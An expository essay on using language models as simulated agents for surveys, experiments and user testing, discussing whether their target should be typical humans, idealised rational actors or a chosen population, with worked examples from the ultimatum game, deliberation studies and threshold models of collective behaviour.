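# Whose behaviour a simulated agent should reproduce: typical humans, idealised rational actors or a chosen population

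## What a simulated agent is and what it can be asked to reproduce

A simulated agent is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to answer or act in place of a person. Researchers use simulated agents as stand-ins for survey respondents and experimental subjects, companies use them to test products and other AI systems, and some developers want them to negotiate or work on one person's behalf. An agent's target is the person, group or ideal whose behaviour it should reproduce. The operator, meaning whoever builds, commissions or runs the simulation, has to choose the target, and telling the agent to "behave like a human" is not enough to specify it.

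In the ultimatum game, an experimenter provisionally gives a sum of money to one player, the proposer, who offers part of it to a second player, the responder. The responder knows the full amount. If the responder accepts the offer, the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The game ends there, and the players usually stay anonymous to each other. Suppose that both care only about their own income and that each knows this about the other. The responder then accepts any positive offer, because refusing it would leave them with nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount possible.

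Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* that university students playing the ultimatum game most often offer half the money, with a mean offer between 40 and 45%, and reject an offer of 20% about half the time. Their own experiments in fifteen small-scale societies produced mean offers from 26% to 58%. A simulated proposer could therefore be correct to offer a quarter of the money or more than half of it, depending on which population it is meant to reproduce. The best offer for a purely self-interested proposer also depends on the responder. If there are 100 dollars to divide, offering 1 dollar is best against a responder who accepts any positive amount. Against students, an offer of 20 dollars earns the proposer only 40 on average, while an even split earns 50 if the responder accepts it.

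Language models have played this game in several ways. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews studies in which models, much like people, refused low offers unless the prompt told them to act as purely rational maximisers. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), models played greedy, fair or selfless characters, and the researchers set in advance the share each character should end up with: at least 70% for a greedy proposer, half for a fair one and at most 30% for a selfless one. These ranges were the researchers' own rule of thumb, based on earlier human experiments.

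### Base models and post-trained models

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by drawing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers start with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of books, news articles, code and forum conversations. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

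Predicting human writing well requires some model of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model completing a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. In the completion, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce that ending, the base model has to track what each character wants and what Linda doesn't know.

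Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into a formula. Write $u$ for what someone says next, $c$ for the conversation so far, and $z$ for the speaker's state (beliefs, emotions, goals), which the text does not spell out. The distribution of human utterances is then

$$p^*(u \mid c) = \int p^*(u \mid c, z)\, p^*(z \mid c)\, dz .$$

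That is an average over everyone who might plausibly be speaking. A base model learns to approximate this average, so it writes as if it first sampled a speaker who fits the context and then wrote what that speaker would say. When there is little context, many different speakers are possible. The approximation also depends on the training text representing people fairly, which Kang and colleagues assume for the sake of argument. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more doubtful that it does, because internet text reflects what people say online rather than what they do elsewhere.

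Developers then train the base model further, in a stage called post-training, so that it gives answers people approve of, follows instructions or reasons its way to correct solutions. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings. They then train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, warns that post-training can introduce biases of its own. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are post-trained models, which many papers call "aligned" models.

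Researchers partly disagree about how post-training affects the range of characters a model can simulate. Marks and colleagues think it mainly refines one character, the helpful Assistant, and that the model still simulates characters as before, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Kang and colleagues think the model settles on one voice and its "personality" hardly responds to context any more. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that base models predict the choices of participants in psychology experiments better than their post-trained versions do. Most simulation studies nevertheless use post-trained models because they are easier to obtain and instruct.

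### Telling a model whom to simulate

The simplest method is persona prompting, in which the operator describes the person in the prompt. The description can be short, as in Anthis and colleagues' example, "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man". *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a longer prompt that instructs the model to role-play a survey participant, lists attributes such as age, religion, education and household income, and adds "Do not hedge or speak in generalities". If the participant has answered earlier questions, the prompt includes those answers too. Base models continue documents and do not reliably follow instructions, so an operator can instead write the start of an interview or a life story and let the model continue in the same voice.

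The same persona prompt can work in one model and fail in another. Lin describes a study that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play adults from the United States or South Korea. Only GPT-4 reproduced the known personality differences between the countries. Naming a group may also steer the model towards text about that group, such as a blog post on race, when the operator wanted text by its members. Some researchers therefore leave the group unstated and use a typical first name or a place, but names also carry associations with income and class.

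A more serious problem is that a handful of traits fits many people. Kang and colleagues point out that two runs from the same short description may produce people who contradict each other even though the model has made no error, because both fit the description. Binz and colleagues tested how much such descriptions help by placing question-and-answer pairs on a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis before the transcript of an experiment. Adding these pairs barely changed the prediction of that participant's choices.

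Richer records of a person make simulations more accurate, at least for attitudes. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults one by one in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study since rewritten around the model Claude Opus 5.5. Each adult had given a two-hour interview to an AI interviewer and filled in long surveys. The researchers withheld each person's answer to a question from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and asked the simulated version to supply it.

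| What the model received | Share of survey answers correct |
|---|---|
| Demographic traits only | 60.4% |
| The person's own short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

Always guessing the most common answer in the sample would have scored 59.3%, so demographic traits added almost nothing. Yet in five economic games played for real money, the interviews and surveys did not improve on demographics, which gives reason to doubt that a long interview will produce a realistic bargainer.

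An operator can also train the model itself further on records of human behaviour. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a version of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, on data from 160 psychology experiments, and report that it predicted people's behaviour better than its base model, even on tasks outside its training. Park and colleagues trained a smaller open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, and reached 75.2%. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues trained models to write the human side of conversations with a chatbot, after finding that better assistants were worse at imitating users. Further training can therefore undo some effects of post-training, if someone has collected data from the right people.

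### Silicon samples, digital twins and user simulators

Most uses of simulated agents take one of three forms. The first is the silicon sample, a set of answers from simulated agents that a researcher uses in place of answers from human respondents. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) traces the term to Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 the demographic profiles of participants in a large American election survey and asked how each would vote. The simulated votes followed the real ones closely in three election years, though not among independents. Researchers need a silicon sample to match the human sample as a group, so each simulated voter does not have to match the real one.

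*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a digital twin as an agent built from one individual's real responses, whose task is to answer new questions as that individual would. It adds that no set of inputs captures a person fully. Toubia and Gui (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published the best-known dataset for building twins. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other topics, which took each person about two and a half hours.

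A user simulator plays the customer or user when developers test or train an AI system. In tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, one language model receives an instruction describing a customer's goal, such as changing a flight, and then talks to the AI agent under test. The agent has to look things up in a database and follow the company's policy. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the customer has received all the necessary information. The instruction specifies what the customer wants but does not fully determine how patient or clear the customer is. Real users are often impatient and unclear, phrasing requests loosely and correcting themselves as they go. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) therefore replaced the simulator with human users and kept everything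 else the same, to measure how much simulated and human users differ.

### The target as a probability distribution

The same notation covers all of these cases. Let $x$ be a situation, including what the agent knows about it, and let $a$ be an action. Then $P_{\text{agent}}(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and $P_{\text{target}}(a \mid x)$ is the same probability for the target. In the ultimatum game, $x$ might be "the proposer offers 20 out of 100", and $a$ is either *accept* or *reject*.

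An operator can estimate the agent's distribution by running it many times and counting. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use a more direct method. They end the prompt at the point where the decision word has to come, read off the probability the model gives to each decision word, and rescale:

$$P_{\text{agent}}(\text{accept} \mid x) = \frac{p(\text{accept})}{p(\text{accept}) + p(\text{reject})} .$$

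If a model puts 0.6 on "accept", 0.3 on "reject" and 0.1 on other words, its probability of accepting is calculated as 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67. This ratio means little when most of the probability is on other words, so comparisons are excluded if either model puts less than 80% on the decision words on average.

Calibration means adjusting the agent until its behaviour matches data from the target. If $\theta$ stands for whatever the operator can change (the prompt, the records, the model's internal parameters) and $D$ for some measure of the distance between two distributions, the operator looks for

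$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, D\big(P_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x),\; P_{\text{agent},\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right],$$

the smallest average distance over the situations of interest.

The formula works equally well for any $P_{\text{target}}$, so it doesn't help to choose one. The probability of accepting the offer of 20% is roughly 0.5 for students and 1 for a player who cares only about income. It is about 0.9 for the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who refused one of ten offers at or below that level. An agent that accepts half the time is well calibrated to the students but badly wrong about the other two. Collecting more data from students would help the agent reproduce their behaviour more accurately, but not that of the Machiguenga.

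The distance $D$ is also a choice, and some choices can make an agent look more accurate than it is. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared twins built from the Twin-2K-500 answers with the same people's responses in 19 new studies. On a measure of how close each twin's answer was to the person's, the twins scored 0.748 out of 1, but a model with no information about the person scored 0.734 and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation, which measures whether people who answered higher than others had twins who did the same, was only 0.20.

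$P_{\text{target}}$ could describe typical humans, in which case the operator estimates it from a broad sample of people. An acceptance probability of 0.5 is then ambiguous, because it fits both a group in which everyone sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses and a group in which half always accept and half always refuse. The operator could also choose a particular population, such as the Machiguenga or an airline's customers, and use data only from its members. The target could even be one person, but it would still be a distribution rather than a fixed list of answers. When Park and colleagues asked their participants the same survey questions two weeks later, only 79.5% of the answers stayed the same.

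The rational actor, a different kind of candidate, is an agent with consistent preferences that always picks the option that serves them best, given its information. The operator can calculate its distribution without data on human behaviour, but someone still has to supply the preferences. Economists often assume self-interest, but a responder who would rather both players get nothing than accept an insulting 20% can refuse the offer and still be consistent.

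Some definitions of social simulation exclude idealised rational actors. Anthis and colleagues, for example, define it as generating data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects, and data from an idealised actor does not fit that definition. An operator may still need such an actor to study how people would act if they reasoned well.

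## Predicting people, judging what they should do, and exploring a theory

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre, and its transport office builds a thousand simulated residents. The office might use them descriptively, to find out what people do, think or will do, such as what share of residents support the charge today or how many cars will enter the centre in the first month. It might also use them normatively, to find out what residents should think of the charge, or what they would think if they had studied the evidence and reasoned well. An economist in the office might instead use them to explore a theory, asking what would happen to traffic if drivers cared only about time and money, without believing that real drivers are like that. Agents that answer one of these questions well may answer the others badly, because each question has its own standard of success.

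### Measuring opinion and forecasting events

Descriptive use covers two tasks, measurement and forecasting, which Recht (2026) distinguishes in *Frontiers in Making up People*, a blog post for a graduate seminar on forecasting. A measurement has to refer to something that already exists and that someone can quantify, while a forecast predicts a quantity that doesn't exist yet. For example, we can measure the percentage of likely voters who would choose a candidate today and forecast the number of ballots the candidate will receive. Recht considers the percentage much less real than the ballots because nobody can ever count it directly.

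A measurement by simulation succeeds if the simulated answers match those of the people being simulated, and researchers usually check this by surveying a sample of them. Smith and colleagues made this comparison for the Pew Research Center in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) and found that digital twins gave poor estimates of American public opinion, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Their *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the simulated respondents also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Recht asks which sample is right, because an online panel of real people has its own errors. That doubt applies to every opinion survey, but it isn't a reason to prefer the simulated answers.

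A forecast is easier to judge because anyone can compare it with what happened, provided that the model had not already read about the outcome. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked how large the effects would be. The results came out only after the models' training data ended. Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, a unit that expresses an effect relative to how much the outcome normally varies. Over 862 forecasts from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. The model's stated ranges of uncertainty were also roughly right.

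Vivalt gave the models a study plan and got back a number, without simulating anyone. A forecaster may therefore not need simulated agents, and one who uses them can tolerate agents that are wrong about individuals, as long as the errors cancel out in the total. The transport office could predict the right number of cars with agents who drive on the wrong days, but it could not use those agents to describe who drives on Mondays.

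Successful forecasts also do not establish why people behave as they do. *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (Recht, 2026) argues that understanding a system should allow some prediction, but that being able to predict a system does not imply understanding it, and that this can be proved mathematically.

### Simulation as a form of theory

Economists usually ask either what *Homo economicus*, their name for the rational actor, would do or what real people did. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, propose a third subject, *Homo silicus*, which is a language model that a researcher provides with money, information and preferences and then puts in a situation. The work, which they first circulated in 2023, looks like experimental research because it has treatments, samples and statistical tests. They argue that it is closer to economic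 theory. (All three have a financial interest in the company behind the software they use.)

Horton and colleagues start from how theorists work. An economist who wonders why large firms pay more than small ones for similar workers may begin with a model of perfect competition, in which no such difference appears. The economist then adds features of real labour markets until the difference appears, and derives testable predictions. A simulation can be used in the same way. If a simulated job seeker choosing between a start-up and a large company mentions the risk of layoffs and the prospects of promotion, the researcher has a possible mechanism to look for in real data. Neither the model nor the simulation is evidence about people until someone tests its predictions against such data. Horton and colleagues therefore think that exploration needs much less proof of accuracy than an estimate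 of how people behave, and they describe *Homo silicus* as "theory in flexibly executable form".

In one study, Horton and colleagues extended a well-known survey question from 1986. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had asked people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars the morning after a snowstorm, and about 82% called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and new shovel prices of 16, 20, 40 and 100 dollars. They collected 100 answers for each combination, 2,400 in all. Agents further to the right were more tolerant of the increases, and agents generally judged larger increases to be less fair.

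GPT-4's training data may have included descriptions of the original study, so Horton and colleagues also translated the question into ten languages, changed the product and the occasion, and had GPT-4 write versions meant to break the pattern. The order from left to right largely held, although in the translated versions the liberal agents were more tolerant than the moderates.

In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical. This does little harm to a directional hypothesis, such as "people further to the right mind price rises less". But the same data would be nearly useless as a survey, because real groups are rarely unanimous and the share of a population that objects to the price depends on how many socialists and libertarians it contains. Horton and colleagues could not say which mixture of personas matched the original respondents. They knew that these people lived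 in Toronto and Vancouver, and guessed that they leaned left.

Their second set of simulations used dictator games, in which one player chooses how to divide money and the other has no say. Charness and Rabin had offered human subjects a choice between two divisions in each game. Horton and colleagues put the same choices to four models, first without any persona. The results differed from the human ones and from each other: Llama-3-70B was rather selfish, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek tended to maximise the players' combined payoff. The researchers then gave the agents one of three instructions:

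- "You only care about fairness between players"
- "You only care about the total payoff of both players"
- "You only care about your own payoff"

The agents chose what their instructions implied, with few exceptions. These games are simple enough that a researcher can calculate the correct choice for each instruction and check the agents without human data. In one game, 52% of the human subjects chose 400 each over an option with a larger total. An agent instructed only to maximise the total should never choose 400 each, so the 52% is irrelevant to whether it works properly.

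Horton and colleagues then looked for the mixture of the three types that would best reproduce the human choices. Let $v_E$, $v_I$ and $v_S$ list how often the efficient, inequality-averse and self-interested agents chose the left-hand option in each game, and let $v_H$ list the same shares for the human subjects. The researchers chose the proportions $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\; \lVert w_E v_E + w_I v_I + w_S v_S - v_H \rVert^2, \qquad w_E + w_I + w_S = 1,\quad w_E, w_I, w_S \ge 0 .$$

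For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 37% efficient, 10% inequality-averse and 53% self-interested. The best mixtures for the other three models gave no weight to the inequality-averse type. Agents sampled in these proportions played more complicated, two-stage games that the researchers had not used in the fitting. The agents' mean squared error against human behaviour was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for agents without personas.

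The agents' task was now to predict the behaviour of Charness and Rabin's human subjects rather than to follow a rule. Horton and colleagues warn that the better fit does not show that people are mixtures of these three types. The zero weights support that warning, since few economists would conclude from them that nobody in the original experiment cared about equality.

Another simulation compared two explanations of the same behaviour. People tend to overvalue small chances of winning money and undervalue large ones, with the opposite pattern for losses. Economists have usually attributed this to attitudes to risk. Oprea offered people sets of 100 boxes, some of which contained money, and asked what guaranteed amount they would consider equally good. In one version, they received the contents of a random box. In the other, they received the average amount across all the boxes, which involved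 no risk, but the same pattern appeared. Oprea concluded that people were reacting to complexity. Other researchers replied that the participants had mistaken the riskless version for a lottery.

Horton and colleagues gave simulated agents both versions and told some of them that they were "very bad at math". The more capable models mostly gave the exact average, but they showed the human pattern most clearly, with and without risk, when given this persona. The result favours Oprea's explanation and suggests an experiment that varies people's ability to calculate. Horton and colleagues say that only human data can settle the dispute.

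The comparison with theory is weakest where the language model supplies its own assumptions. In an economic model, the conclusion follows from written premises, and a reader can check each step. Horton and colleagues asked 43 language models to choose between two applicants for a dishwashing job, with and without a minimum wage of 15 dollars an hour. The minimum wage led the models to hire workers with about one more month of experience on average. When the prompt also stated that the typical wage was 12 dollars, the difference grew to about three months, probably because the models had otherwise inferred a typical wage from what the applicants asked for. Horton and colleagues reply that human subjects fill in missing details too. They also see an advantage in having less control, because a researcher who programs the agents' rules in a conventional simulation can build in the result. Both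 points are fair, but a researcher who gets a surprising result from a language model still has to find out which assumption produced it. Varying the wording and publishing the code, as they recommend, helps with this but does not make the result a deduction from the theory.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, go further and argue that social simulation should aim mainly to explain social patterns and generate hypotheses, ahead of both copying reality and predicting it. The example they want to follow is Schelling's 1971 work on segregation. In Schelling's simulation, households moved when too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group, and separate neighbourhoods formed even though the households would have accepted mixed ones. Schelling did not have to reproduce an actual city. A detailed copy would have needed many more assumptions,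 which make it easier to fit past data by accident and harder to see what causes the pattern.

Wu and colleagues are also sceptical of simulated predictions because many concern past events that may be in the model's training data. Vivalt's forecasts avoid this problem, so the criticism applies to the way many researchers test their simulations, not to forecasting in general. The case for explanation is strongest within social science, whereas a transport office deciding how many extra buses to run needs a number, even if nobody can explain it. Even when the goal is explanation, Wu and colleagues want simulations to match the main patterns in human data, including how much people differ from each other, which language models tend to understate.

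### A simulated public in South Korea

Normative uses are harder to test, because records of how people behave can't show what they ought to do. The operator has to choose a standard and argue for it. The standard for an individual's choices might be consistency with the person's own preferences, though critics dispute whether this is enough. The standard for a public debate might be that participants hear all sides and respond to reasons.

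Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, distinguish between judging a simulated debate normatively, by how balanced, inclusive and reasoned it is, and descriptively, by how closely it resembles real deliberation. They put eight two-answer policy questions from two national surveys to 640 detailed personas of South Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. With their main model, GPT-6-sol, the share of personas choosing an answer differed from the share in the survey by about 30 percentage points on average. For example, nearly every persona preferred promoting flexible work to raising parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of the survey's respondents.

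The personas also misrepresented the differences between groups. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between demographic groups, such as older and younger people. The personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10. Personas with detailed life stories did no better than those with only the four demographic traits. The other five models were 23 to 31 points away from the surveys.

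Jang and colleagues then placed the personas in groups of six, with three on each side of a question, for three rounds of debate. Between 35% and 50% changed their position. Two other language models scored the debates on measures that researchers use for human deliberation. The debates scored about 2 out of 3 for giving reasons, and between 1.2 and 1.4 out of 2 for respect and for concern with the common good. The score for responding to other participants rose from 0.70 to 0.94 out of 1 over the three rounds. Most agents gave reasons for both sides.

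To test whether the agents had influenced each other, the researchers repeated the debates with each agent seeing only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, the groups ended up divided in nearly the same way, so hearing the others had done little to determine the outcome. The isolated agents scored at least as well for reasons, common good and respect. Groups in which nobody changed position scored 1.95 for respect, compared with 1.25 for groups in which someone did.

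The last part of the study compares simulated citizens with real ones. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered surveys before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day meeting. For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from individual records from the first survey, using age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides and then debated in groups of six.

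| Stage | Real panel: support for resuming | Six models: lowest to highest support |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After reading the materials | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

These percentages leave out people and agents who chose neither side. All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel recommended resuming it. When asked directly, without a persona, every model correctly stated what the panel had recommended. The simulated debate was much more limited than a three-day meeting with experts and moderators, so it may have left out something that mattered. But that cannot explain why five of the six models were already significantly wrong before any information or debate.

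The agents' majority opinion would be wrong as a description of the Korean public, although someone who read only the transcripts of their polite, reasoned discussions might trust it. The real panel's disagreement doesn't by itself make that opinion wrong about what should be done, since real panels can make mistakes. But the authority of a deliberated opinion should come from people answering each other's reasons, and the agents reached much the same conclusions alone. Jang and colleagues see a more modest use in collecting arguments for human readers to consider, but add that this use needs its own evidence, which their opinion surveys could not provide.

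### From the purpose to the target

These cases suggest that an operator's purpose settles which target is right. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An operator runs a simulation in order to support some claim, and the purpose determines whom or what the claim is about.
2. The agents' behaviour supports the claim only if it matches the behaviour of that person, group or ideal, in the respects on which the claim depends.
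3. Measuring, forecasting, judging what people should do and exploring a theory generally lead to claims about different people or ideals.
4. An operator who states the purpose has therefore also settled the target, and a close match with a different target is no support for the claim.

The argument works only if the operator states the purpose precisely. "Finding out what Koreans think about the reactors" could mean the opinion of all adults or only of those living near the plant, and their opinion before or after they have studied the question. A normative purpose leaves even more open. Two officials might agree to simulate what residents should choose but disagree about whether an ideal resident considers other people's interests. They would agree that the target is an ideal, but would still have to settle which one.

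How closely the agents must match their target depends on the claim. Horton and colleagues' shovel buyers can be unrealistically unanimous if the claim concerns only the direction of an effect, and a forecaster can accept errors that cancel out. One agent can also represent two targets if they behave the same way. For example, typical people and perfectly rational ones will nearly always give the same answer when asked whether they would like 5 dollars or 10. An operator who relies on such an overlap has to show that it exists.

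Many projects have several purposes at once, so it is doubtful that a simulation has a single correct target. Horton and colleagues first used their agents to express a theory and then to predict human choices. Ordinary polling already combines measuring with forecasting, as Recht describes in *Polls Without People* (2026). Pollsters cannot obtain truly random samples, so they give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, often estimating the weights with a statistical model. They can also start with a model's prediction of the answers and use real respondents only to correct it. The choice of model can change the result by more than the poll's stated margin of error.

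This mixture of methods is compatible with the argument. If a pollster uses a predictive model to estimate what adults think today, the target is still today's adults. The difficulty arises when one set of agents has to support several claims. *Different Modelling Purposes* (2019), a paper on simulations of social phenomena, gives the sensible rule that a model built for one purpose needs a new justification when someone uses it for another, even if the code is identical. The Korean agents' arguments, for example, might be worth reading even though their votes misrepresent the public. The argument should therefore assign a target to each claim rather than to each simulation. If two claims require incompatible behaviour, such as how residents would vote now and how they would vote if fully informed, the operator needs two sets of agents.

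Another objection is that choosing a purpose is itself a value judgement. In *Beyond the Forecast* (2026), Recht holds that even making a forecast requires people to set out what they value in the futures they imagine. The value judgement is even clearer in the reactor case, where a government can ask what the public thinks now or what it would think after careful study. Preferring either question means deciding how much uninformed opinion should count. The transport office makes a similar judgement if it simulates how many drivers will pay the charge but never asks whether they consider it fair.

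The objection is correct, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the conclusion is only about which target follows once someone has chosen a purpose. However, the objection does mean that an operator cannot defend a target as a purely technical choice. Value judgements are also involved after the purpose is clear, for instance when the office decides whether commuters from outside the city count among the people affected.

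An operator can also change the purpose after seeing the results. Horton and colleagues warn that researchers can try one prompt after another until they get the answer they want, and redescribing the purpose allows something similar. If the simulated residents are nothing like the real ones, the office can call its failed survey an exploration of ideas, or say that it was simulating better-informed residents all along. Stating the purpose and the target before running the simulation makes this much harder.

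## Typical humans: the average person or the spread of people

An operator who asks for agents that behave like typical humans could want them to reproduce the mean, the mode (the most common behaviour) or the full distribution of behaviour. Suppose that 60 out of 100 residents never drive into the city centre and the other 40 drive there five days a week. The mean is two days a week, although nobody drives on exactly two days. The mode is zero days, and the distribution is 60 people at zero and 40 at five.

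If the transport office builds 100 identical agents that each drive in two days a week, they will make the correct 200 trips a week. But the office will conclude that a charge affects all 100 residents when it affects only 40. Agents built on the mode would produce no traffic. The office needs agents that reproduce the distribution to get both the number of trips and the number of people affected right.

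The mean and the mode are still the best answers to some questions. If an operator has to predict the same number for everyone, the mean gives the smallest average squared error and the mode gives the most exact matches. This matters when researchers score simulations by the share of individual answers they get right. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and the operator knows nothing else about them. Agents that always answer yes will match 60% of these people. Agents that answer yes with probability 0.6 will match fewer of them on average:

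$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52 .$$

Yet the second set of agents reproduces the survey result, while the first set makes a divided public look unanimous. A high share of correct individual answers is therefore poor evidence that a silicon sample has the right spread.

### A riot that depends on one person

The spread of people can matter even more when they react to each other. In a 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. Let $F(k)$ be the number of people whose threshold is $k$ or lower, and let $n_t$ be the number rioting after step $t$. Then

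$$n_{t+1} = F(n_t), \qquad n_0 = 0,$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(n) = n$.

Suppose the people in a crowd of 100 have thresholds for joining a riot of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until everyone has joined. If all 100 people instead had the crowd's average threshold of 49.5, nobody would start a riot.

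If one threshold in the first crowd changes from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still starts rioting, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters first.

| Thresholds in the crowd | Mean | Standard deviation | Final number of rioters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., 99 | 49.50 | 28.87 | 100 |
| 49.5 for everyone | 49.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, ..., 99 | 49.51 | 28.85 | 1 |

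The mode doesn't help either. The most common threshold in the last crowd is 2, and a crowd where everyone had that threshold would stay peaceful. More worrying, the first and last crowds have almost the same mean and standard deviation but opposite outcomes, so an operator could match both statistics very closely and still be wrong about whether the crowd riots.

No survey could measure thresholds precisely enough to rule this out. An operator can instead estimate the distribution in the wider population, draw many crowds from it and report how often each outcome occurs. If each of 100 people is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 99, the chance that nobody has threshold 0, and so nobody riots, is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Everyone riots in only about 3% of crowds. A forecast based on one simulated crowd would hide this uncertainty, even if that crowd were perfectly realistic.

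Many social outcomes are less sensitive to how much the agents vary. Wu and colleagues mention a language-model version of Schelling's segregation model in which separate neighbourhoods formed even though the agents were fairly similar. They also accept that a researcher needs less variety when studying a central tendency, or whether a stable outcome exists rather than how a society reaches it. But when the agents are nearly identical, researchers can often work out the result mathematically, so they have less reason to run a simulation.

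### The average persona

Language models have trouble reproducing the spread of people. Wu and colleagues describe the models' tendency to act as an "average persona", giving answers that are common in the population and leaving out much of the variation between people. Assigning varied personas does not guarantee varied behaviour. In one simulated evacuation that they cite, agents with different personas differed as groups, but individual agents took surprisingly similar routes.

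Their clearest example is a guessing game. Each player names a number, usually between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did. These numbers are easy to explain, since 50 is the middle of the range, 33 is about two thirds of 50, and 66 is about two thirds of 100. People also chose many numbers between the peaks, which GPT-4 chose much less often.

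Wu and colleagues classify this as a case where the mean is right but the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is too low. But matching peaks are evidence about the most common answers rather than the mean. If players choose only 33, 50 or 66, their mean choice could be anywhere from 33 to 66, depending on how many choose each number. Someone who wants to know which number wins would have to check the mean separately.

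Market experiments show a similar result. Wu and colleagues report that simulated traders reproduced the large-scale patterns of human markets, but their behaviour varied significantly less than that of human participants. A simulation with too little variation could get the price right and the amount of trading wrong. For example, if one trader thinks a share is worth 90 dollars and another thinks it is worth 110, they can both gain by trading at 100. If both value it at 100, the price may still be 100, but neither has a reason to trade.

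Wu and colleagues trace the average persona to the way models learn to predict text, which they think rewards common expressions and suppresses rare ones. This is probably only part of the explanation. Suppose 90% of writers in some context say A and 10% say B, and a model gives A the probability $q$. The average penalty in pre-training is

$$-0.9 \ln q - 0.1 \ln (1-q),$$

which is smallest when $q$ is 0.9. A model that never wrote B would do very badly on this measure. So pre-training rewards the right proportions, at least among the people who wrote the text, although a model may fail to learn patterns that are rare or hard to recognise. Variety can also disappear later, because post-training narrows the range of answers or because the operator always takes the model's most probable answer. Someone who does the latter has chosen the mode as the target, perhaps without noticing.

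### Four combinations of mean and variance

Wu and colleagues suggest checking the mean and the variance separately, which gives four cases. For example, five residents might be willing to pay at most 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars to drive into the centre. Their average limit is 5 dollars, and two of them would pay a charge of 6 dollars. The table gives a simulated version of these residents for each case.

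| Mean | Variance | Most that each simulated resident would pay | Number paying a charge of 6 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2 |
| Right | Too low | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 3 |
| Wrong | Too low | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 5 |

If a simulation has the wrong mean but the right variance, the operator may be able to correct it. Here every agent would pay 2 dollars too much, so the operator could subtract 2 dollars from each amount, if there is enough human data to detect the error. Applying the same correction to the last row would give five residents who would each pay 5 dollars. The mean would be right, but the simulation would still predict that nobody pays.

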